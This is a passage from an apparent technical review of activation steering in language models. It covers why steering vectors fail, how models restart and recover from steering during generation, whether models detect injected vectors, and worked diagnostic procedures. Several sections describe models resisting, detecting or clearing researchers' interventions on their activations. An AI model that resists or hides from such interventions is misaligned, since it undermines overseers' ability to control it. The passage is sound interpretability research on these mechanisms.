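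Shih and colleagues' add-then-subtract test is also inconclusive, because partial cancellation could distort its result. All of these responses occur while the model computes a single token, whereas the verbal self-correction studied in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) takes place over many tokens.

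## Recovery from steering while text is being generated

A model that writes a long answer has many chances to undo the effect of steering, because each token it generates becomes part of its input and influences the later ones. Suppose steering makes a model write about cooking when asked how to organize a closet. The mismatch between the cooking text and the question may lead the model back to closets, even though the researcher is still adding the vector at every token.

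Unlike self-repair and counterweights, recovery during generation cannot affect the first token after the prompt, because the model has not yet written anything to recover from.

### How often models start again

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measures this kind of recovery, which it calls endogenous steering resistance. The researchers asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability or fold a fitted sheet. At every generated token, they added the direction of one sparse autoencoder feature to the model's activations. They chose features with concrete topics and excluded the 100 that were most active when the model answered the same question without steering, so that the vector would steer the model towards an irrelevant topic.

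The strength needed varied between vectors, so the researchers calibrated each vector separately, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts, marking a new one wherever the response explicitly started over with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". The judge scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the vector's topic. A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

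In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while a steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was much better, scoring 75 compared with 0 for the first, although it included a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 responses. The other models, Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2, recovered in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart, so steering caused the restarts. Only one model had a clearly higher recovery rate, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the difference comes from size, training or architecture.

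The table shows how Llama 3.3 70B responded when the researchers changed the conditions.

| Condition | Responses with a restart | Responses that recovered | Share of restarts that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| Prompt asks for self-monitoring | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |
| 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
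| Vectors made from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% | 67% |

The self-monitoring prompt, which told the model to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, made restarts four times as common but no more likely to help. The result for Wikipedia vectors comes from only 278 responses, but it suggests that recovery is not limited to sparse autoencoder directions.

The researchers found the 26 features by comparing answers paired with the right question to answers paired with the wrong one. Switching these features off removed about a quarter of the restarts, while switching off random features with similar activity removed none. On 20 new questions, switching off all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, a difference of only about three recoveries in 240 responses.

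In most conditions, about half of the restarts helped, meaning that they raised the score by any amount. Noisy scoring could produce a similar share even if second attempts were no better than first ones, so some of the 3.8 per cent may not be real recovery.

The recovery rate also depends on answer length. If each off-topic sentence has a 0.8 per cent chance of prompting a restart, an answer of ten such sentences has a 7.7 per cent chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰) of containing at least one. If half of the restarts help, 3.9 per cent of these answers recover. With the same chance per sentence, an answer of 100 off-topic sentences has a 55 per cent chance of containing a restart.

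Longer answers do not always weaken steering. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer, and the effect did not fade towards the end. But the vectors reduced expressions of doubt, which may also have made the model less likely to correct itself.

### Off-topic text without steering

To test whether a restart requires the vector or only the off-topic text, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B, without steering, the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as the start of its own answer and let it continue. The model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the inserted text, and about 95 per cent of these restarts improved the answer. With steering active on the same questions, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

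Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. The size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers, which excluded those where the steered model had corrected itself early. The 95 per cent figure also comes from only about 73 restarts.

The difference may arise because steering makes the off-topic text seem intended to the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, forced Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had added a vector for that word to the activations before the answer. Adding the vector afterwards had no such effect. A vector for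 body positions might similarly make a paragraph about body positions seem intended.

The control also removes two influences at once. It stops adding the vector to new tokens, and it recomputes the stored activations for the earlier text without the vector. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found that such stored activations can affect later choices. They had models process fixed descriptions of two meaningless "zones" and added a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states during one zone's text. They then switched steering off and asked which zone the model would choose. In five of seven models, the choice shifted in the direction of the vector, even though the text was identical in every condition. In *VERS*, by contrast, the stored activations from steering hardly changed later tokens. Keeping the steered activations while no longer adding the vector to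 new tokens would separate the two influences on recovery.

### Staying on topic after a correction

A second control tests whether the first few relevant sentences a model writes after restarting are enough to keep the rest of its answer on topic, without any resistance to the vector. The researchers took 447 episodes of recovery and used a simpler relevance score. Steered text averaged 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 when it followed an on-topic passage of the same length as the corrected part of the original answer. The text the model wrote after correcting itself averaged 54.5.

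Relevant context thus accounts for about 22 of the 46 points gained. The researchers mainly want to explain the rest, and suggest that the correction may provide better context than a generic passage or may trigger an internal mechanism that resists the vector.

Selection is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. The study counts an episode as recovery only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, so the corrected texts were selected for success and the comparison texts were not. A fairer test would generate many new steered continuations from each restart point, including restarts that failed, and average all their scores.

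### Monitoring, visible text or habit

The model may restart because it monitors its internal state, because it responds to the text it has written, or because it repeats a habit learned in training. Each explanation is compatible with some of this evidence.

The most direct evidence is that visible text triggers recovery, because inserted text makes models restart even without steering. Other kinds of error also trigger recovery. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers altered written reasoning and let models continue from it, and the models corrected the error unprompted in 27 per cent of continuations.

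Smaller models may fail to recover because they don't detect their mistakes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four models of 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after each step of a mathematics problem. At the first wrong step, their average stated confidence was at least 95 per cent. Replacing the stated confidence with 10 per cent raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points compared with replacing it with 95 per cent. The models could therefore correct some errors once the text contained a low confidence rating.

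The same intervention also made models abandon correct reasoning, lowering the share of problems they solved by up to 22.8 percentage points. Models can therefore restart in response to words of doubt rather than an error, as they would if restarting were a learned habit.

A fine-tuning experiment in the steering study also shows that restarting and recovering are separate abilities. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers that go off topic and then restart after an admission of the mistake. The more of these examples the training data contained, the more often the steered model restarted, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. However, Llama 3.3 70B never restarted on these questions without steering, so habit alone does not explain when it restarts.

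The best evidence for internal monitoring comes from *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which found a direction in Qwen3 8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. On competition mathematics problems, the activation along this direction dropped just before the model changed course. Steering towards low values made the model backtrack more often, and steering towards high values made it backtrack less. A vector meant for something else could therefore directly change how often the model backtracks if it overlapped with this direction.

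The model could compute such an internal signal by reading the visible text, so the signal is consistent with the explanation from that text. The same is true of the 26 features. They were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers that needed no correction, but the researchers had selected them using mismatched text without steering. Monitoring would be a separate explanation only if the model responded to the added vector itself, before any off-topic words appeared.

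### Whether models detect the added vector

Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. With the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before the concept had appeared in its answer. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In other cases, Opus 4.1 commented on the injection only after writing the injected word, which is more like the recoveries in the steering study.

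In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector at one of ten positions in a fixed prompt and asked the model which position had changed. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not get help from its own generated text. Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters chose correctly in 44 to 66 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. However, these results cover only the 300 concepts that each model located best.

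However, a broader test in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found that none of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters reported deliberate changes to their internal computations better than chance. In two of the models, a simple classifier trained on the activations detected the changes with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models did not use in their answers. Some apparent successes may also reflect a general bias towards answering "yes". In Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole increase in "yes" answers to this bias, because steering had the same effect on unrelated factual questions.

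Training after pretraining seems to determine whether models report what they detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about equally often with and without one. The instruction-tuned version detected 10.8 per cent of injections with no false alarms. Removing its refusal direction raised detection to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent.

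A model that can detect a steering vector may still fail to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injected vectors, and the best model detected 95.5 per cent of them. They then steered five of the trained models towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the wrong answer more often than before the training, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

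This result shows that a model can report a vector accurately and still follow it, but it does not prove that detection makes a model easier to steer. At high steering strengths, the untrained models often wrote gibberish, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. The training also weakened the models in other ways. Without any steering, one model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 1 per cent to 23 per cent.

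A model may do better if it can act on what it detects. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo 2 32B a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its activations. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns when the adjustment was a vector for unpleasant states, compared with about 7 per cent for random directions. It could read what it had written under steering, so it may have responded to the gloomy text rather than to the vector.

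### How many failures recovery can explain

Even if every recovery in Llama 3.3 70B completely cancelled the vector's effect, the average effect would fall by only about 4 per cent. Most of the steering failures described earlier occurred in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the models of that size in this study recovered less than 1 per cent of the time.

The recovery rate is probably even lower for the behaviours people usually want to steer. The researchers excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. A flattering answer still addresses the question, so it is harder to recognize as abnormal than a paragraph about body positions in an explanation of probability. Stronger steering would not necessarily produce more recoveries. In a separate test of ten strengths, recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated level, although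 the peak rate of 1.0 per cent represents only two or three responses.

The metric also misses some recoveries, because a model can gradually return to the question without saying that it is starting over. The researchers tried a second judge that looked for these gradual shifts, and checked 40 of its ratings against a person's. Responses that the judge rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery averaged 3.3 from the person, and some had never gone off topic. The researchers therefore did not use this judge for their results, and how often models recover this way remains unknown.

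Silent recovery might explain why some vectors have little effect on long answers, but it cannot explain why steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of inputs in the tests by Braun and colleagues. Those tests scored a single answer token, before the model had written any text of its own.

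## Finding which cause is behind a given failure

A steering vector that fails may only need a different layer or strength, so those should be checked first. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful vector often exists even for concepts that seem impossible to steer, but that finding the right layer and strength can take many trials. They searched for the best settings for 20 concepts in three models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. Steering tended to work best at layers where the training differences agreed most. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the average number of trials needed to come within 5 per cent of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. However, this restriction noticeably hurt the result in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept.

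A direction can also appear to fail because of the range of strengths tested. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered with directions from sparse autoencoders and recorded the lowest strength at which each raised refusals by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, 2 of 75 directions at layer 20 did not reach this threshold at any strength up to 20. At layer 36, 46 of 100 did not, and many of those might have worked at a higher strength. The right strength also varies between inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others.

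If no setting works, the pattern of failure gives some indication of the cause.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Measurement that tests it | What else could produce the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved concept | Output skips intermediate values, and the effect depends on the starting value | Compare a curved and a straight route through the same dimensions | Separate directions for separate kinds of input |
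| Direction differs between inputs | A steady share of inputs moves backwards, even at low strength | Compare training differences within and between questions, then try one vector per group | Later layers that respond differently to the same shift |
| Noisy or confounded vector | Results change with the choice of training pairs | Rebuild the vector from more pairs, and from pairs matched for wording | Genuine differences between the kinds of input in each set |
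| Off-distribution activation | Steering works at low strength, and the text breaks down at high strength | Move the steered activation closer to natural ones and see whether the text recovers | Normalization, or a few tokens that come to dominate the output |
| Normalization | The effect levels off, and is weaker on longer activations | Calculate the angle and length after steering, or add the vector after the normalization step | Later layers whose response saturates |
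| Opposition from later layers | The vector's direct effect is larger than its total effect | Freeze later components at their unsteered values | Normalization, or later layers that use the vector for something else |
| Recovery during generation | The first words shift, but the later text returns to normal | Score early and late text separately, and continue steered text without the vector | A vector that only influences how an answer opens |

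Curvature and input-dependent directions are especially hard to tell apart. Raval and colleagues computed local steering directions for eight concepts and found clearer clusters for behaviours such as power-seeking than for traits such as humour. Either a curved surface or a model with a separate direction for each kind of input would produce such clusters.

### Agreement within and between questions

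Training differences can disagree because the pairs are poor or because the direction changes between inputs. Robertson and colleagues distinguish these causes by combining 5 contrasting pairs of instructions with 100 questions, which gives 500 differences. If differences that share a question disagree, the problem is the instructions, and better ones may help. If they agree within each question but not between questions, the direction depends on the input. Concepts with more disagreement between questions had lower best results, but the correlation of −0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation, so other causes must matter too.

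In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) examined why such measurements predict steering. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the difference of means divided by the total variance within the two groups. Across 38 datasets, its correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in six models. They then built artificial activations from one known concept direction plus random amounts of other directions. In these data, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the known direction, and almost no correlation with how much the directions overlapped. A low ratio may therefore mean that the vector points in the wrong direction. But every artificial dataset had a single true direction, so the experiment did not test what happens when the direction varies.

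### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a researcher wants a model to correct its users more readily and builds a vector v from 5 pairs of instructions and 100 questions. At α = 2, the logit difference rises by about 0.3 on average, but it falls on 35 per cent of inputs. Raising α to 10 makes the text incoherent.

The researcher first checks how well the training differences agree. The average cosine is 0.60 between differences that share a question and 0.10 between differences from separate questions, so the instructions are fine, but the direction changes between questions. Grouping similar differences splits the questions into 65 about facts and 35 about the user's own writing. The average cosine between questions is 0.40 within a group and −0.26 across groups. Since v is the simple average of the differences, its cosine with a difference is about 0.53 for facts and −0.09 for writing, so it should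 work on factual questions and slightly backfire on writing questions. The test results match, with a rise of 0.5 on factual questions and a fall of 0.1 on writing questions.

The researcher next checks how far steering moves activations from natural ones. In a large sample of ordinary text, a typical activation lies 15 units from its nearest neighbour. Since v has length 4, the push is 8 units long at α = 2 and 40 at α = 10. If the push is perpendicular to the line joining the activation to its neighbour, the distance grows to √(15² + 8²) = 17 at α = 2 and √(15² + 40²) = 43 at α = 10. The reversals already occur at α = 2, where the activation is still fairly ordinary, so distance does not explain them. It could explain the incoherent text, so the researcher applies the denoising correction of Luo and colleagues at α = 10. Most of the fluency returns, but answers about writing still move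 the wrong way.

The angle and norm lead to a similar conclusion. If the activation has length 50 and the push is perpendicular to it, steering at α = 2 turns the activation by 9° and barely lengthens it. Steering at α = 10 turns it by 39° and lengthens it to 64, so normalization then shrinks the original content to 78 per cent of its size. Normalization may therefore contribute to the incoherence, but hardly to the reversals.

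To test whether the shift persists, the researcher subtracts the unsteered activation from the steered one at every later layer and measures the difference along v. At α = 2, the shift starts at 8 and is still 7 at the last layer for both kinds of question. If it had shrunk to 1 only on writing questions, later layers would probably have been removing the vector on those questions. Even when the shift persists, later layers may still oppose the steering, because a component can lower the target answer's logit without adding anything along −v.

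The researcher therefore freezes the output of every later component at its unsteered value, so v can affect the logits only directly. The logit difference then rises by 0.05 for both kinds of question, which means later layers add 0.45 on factual questions and subtract 0.15 on writing questions. A counterweight would cancel the same share of the signal in both cases, so this does not look like one. Freezing later components one at a time does not remove the reversal either.

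The researcher still has to find out whether the model encodes the behaviour differently in the two groups or responds differently to the same encoding. She builds one vector from each group and rescales both to length 4, since a longer vector could have a larger effect just because of its length. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also matches lengths when it compares vectors. At α = 2, each vector raises the logit difference by 0.6 on its own group. Averaging over two conflicting directions therefore caused the reversals, and steering too strongly caused the incoherent text. If the writing vector had also failed on writing questions, the response of the later layers would have been the more likely cause.

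### Which components carry a refusal vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, applied this kind of test to real refusal vectors in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering. For every connection between two components, they estimated how much replacing the unsteered value with the steered one pushed the model towards the next word it predicted when steered. They then kept the steered values only on the highest-ranked connections and reset the rest. Keeping 8 to 11 per cent of the connections was enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect, while the remaining connections alone recovered almost none.

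To find out what those connections carry, the researchers froze parts of the attention mechanism. Attention scores determine how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors determine what information is taken from it. The table shows how often the models still answered harmless requests when the steering vector pushed them to refuse.

| Intervention during steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
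|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Attention scores frozen | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| Value vectors frozen | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Steering vector subtracted from the input to the value vectors | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| Steering vector subtracted from the input to the feed-forward networks | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Freezing the attention scores reduced the steering effect by 8.8 per cent and freezing the value vectors reduced it by 64 per cent, averaged over steering towards and away from refusal. So the vector mostly changes the information that attention moves between tokens, and hardly affects how strongly tokens attend to each other. One attention head in Gemma still counteracted the steering by removing concepts related to harm.

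These results describe successful steering, because Cheng and colleagues mapped the connections using only inputs on which the vector had changed the model's answer. They also studied one layer per model and one behaviour. Explaining a failure would require repeating the measurement on inputs where steering failed, to see where the signal stops.

Freezing one component at a time can also miss a role that several components share. In experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, two neurons shared the true-or-false signal, and either could carry part of it when the other could not. As a result, changing both neurons together at low doses moved later components by more than the sum of their separate effects.

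### Different vectors with the same effect

Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-of-means vector with two vectors trained by other methods. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections important to each overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and the connections found for one vector also worked for the others. Vectors with quite different directions can therefore act through the same components. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found over 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all made a model write code.

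*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) explains mathematically why behavioural tests at low strength cannot show which of several vectors represents a concept. To first order, adding a steering vector v at strength α changes the logits by αJ(h)v, where J(h) is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation h. The vectors v and v + u therefore have the same effect whenever J(h)u = 0. For example, if small changes to an activation affect the logits only through its first entry, (2, 0) and (2, 5) steer identically at low strength. They may still fail differently at higher strength, because (2, 5) is 2.7 times as long and will take the activation out of its natural range sooner.

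Their experiments support this less strongly than the paper suggests. They added random perpendicular directions to vectors for five traits, such as formality, and scored the text with classifiers. The scores differed by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is conventionally negligible. But a perpendicular addition as long as the steering vector changed the logits 54 to 105 per cent as much as steering did, so the classifiers evidently did not detect large changes in the output. In another test, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced similar scores in Llama 3.1 8B, but this could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

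Still, different internal changes can produce similar behaviour, as with the register edit and function vector of Shih and colleagues, so a good score does not identify the mechanism.

### Whether the model can read the concept

Billa tried to predict steering failures from the unsteered model. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then ranks first. Billa also used a small neural network to adjust each activation before this step, which makes it possible to detect information that the output step cannot decode directly. For geography questions in Gemma 2 2B, the correct answer ranked first on 28 per cent of prompts at the best layer without the network and 100 per cent with it.

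In each of five models, peak linear accessibility had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across 24 concepts with two possible answers. Many concepts scored near zero on both measures, which inflates these figures. Among concepts with accessibility above 10 per cent, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

Accessibility was far more informative than an ordinary classifier, which identified the target answer with over 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. Parity was one exception. Steering hardly affected this concept, yet its accessibility reached 27 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. When Billa passed the parity vector through the output step, the target word ranked only 13,440th.

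Billa also took five measurements for each prompt on which steering had failed to make the target the top answer. Automatic clustering on these measurements found four types of prompt. The share of each type varied among the three sets of questions.

| Failure type | Share of failures | Defining measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | Activation on the negative side of the steering vector |
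| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | Same measurements as successes, with the correct word ranked second to fifth |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random pushes change the output a lot |
| Low engagement | about 10% | Small pushes change little, and the concept is weak |

The label "wrong direction" only describes where an activation lies relative to the steering vector, although Billa interprets it as missing knowledge in the model. Billa steered prompts whose correct answer was not the target, so many of their activations should lie on the negative side. A push of 3 moves an activation from −2 to +1 along the vector, and the answer may well follow. The label therefore doesn't mean that steering moved the output backwards. An activation at +1 can also belong to an anti-steerable input if later layers respond to the push in the opposite way. To establish a cause, one would have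 to move the activations labelled "wrong direction" to the positive side and check whether the answer changes.

### Steering that standard readouts miss

Billa concludes that no steering method can work where even the trained network fails to find the answer. Nadaf's results contradict this, at least for function vectors. Nadaf built these by subtracting the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them, and tested them on 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, or 72 combinations. In 10 combinations, steering succeeded although the logit lens found the answer in no more than 10 per cent of unsteered prompts at any layer. A trained network recovered the answer in five of these, but no readout worked in the other five, three of which involved naming an object's colour.

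The vectors in the two studies carry different kinds of information. Billa's vectors separate one answer from others, so they work best where the output step can decode that answer. Nadaf's function vectors seem to specify the task, and later layers then compute the answer. This would explain why they worked best at early layers and why passing them through the output step produced mostly unrelated tokens.

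Some of the gap may come from scoring. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, but used the logit lens to check only the next token. With capital cities in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88 per cent accuracy, yet the answer showed up in the logit lens in at most 7.8 per cent of cases, even after steering. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token, so in many cases the answer probably appeared in a later token.

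The results also differed between models. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, steering raised the readout for object colours from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent. A flat readout after steering is therefore poor evidence that the vector had no effect on later layers, and it has to be compared with the model's output.

### When several causes combine

A poorly aligned vector needs more strength, which can itself cause a failure. In the worked diagnosis, suppose a factual question needs a shift of 12.5 units along its own direction. The cosine between that direction and v is 0.53, so the push must be 12.5 / 0.53 = 23.6 units long. That push also moves the activation 20 units sideways, which does nothing for the behaviour. The harm this does depends on whether the push runs along the activation manifold or cuts across it, as in the model of Xu and colleagues.

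If later layers also cancel 70 per cent of the effect, the push has to be 23.6 / 0.3 = 79 units long, which exceeds the activation's own length of 50. Neither problem alone requires a push that long, but together they do, and the resulting activation is unnatural and dominated by v after normalization. The output would look as if excessive strength were the only cause.

Discarding broken text can hide such a combination. Khan and colleagues removed about 24 per cent of outputs at one layer as degenerate before scoring refusals. The filter keeps gibberish from counting as a refusal or an answer, but a vector's score then doesn't reflect how often the vector broke the text.

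Fixing one cause at a time can also mislead. Suppose steering requires a push of 79 units, but the text breaks down above 40. A perfectly aligned vector would reduce the required push to 42 units if the opposition stayed the same, so steering would still fail. Removing the opposition but keeping the poorly aligned vector would reduce it to 24 units, and steering would work. A researcher who had tried only a better vector would conclude that alignment didn't matter, even though improving it had nearly halved the required push.
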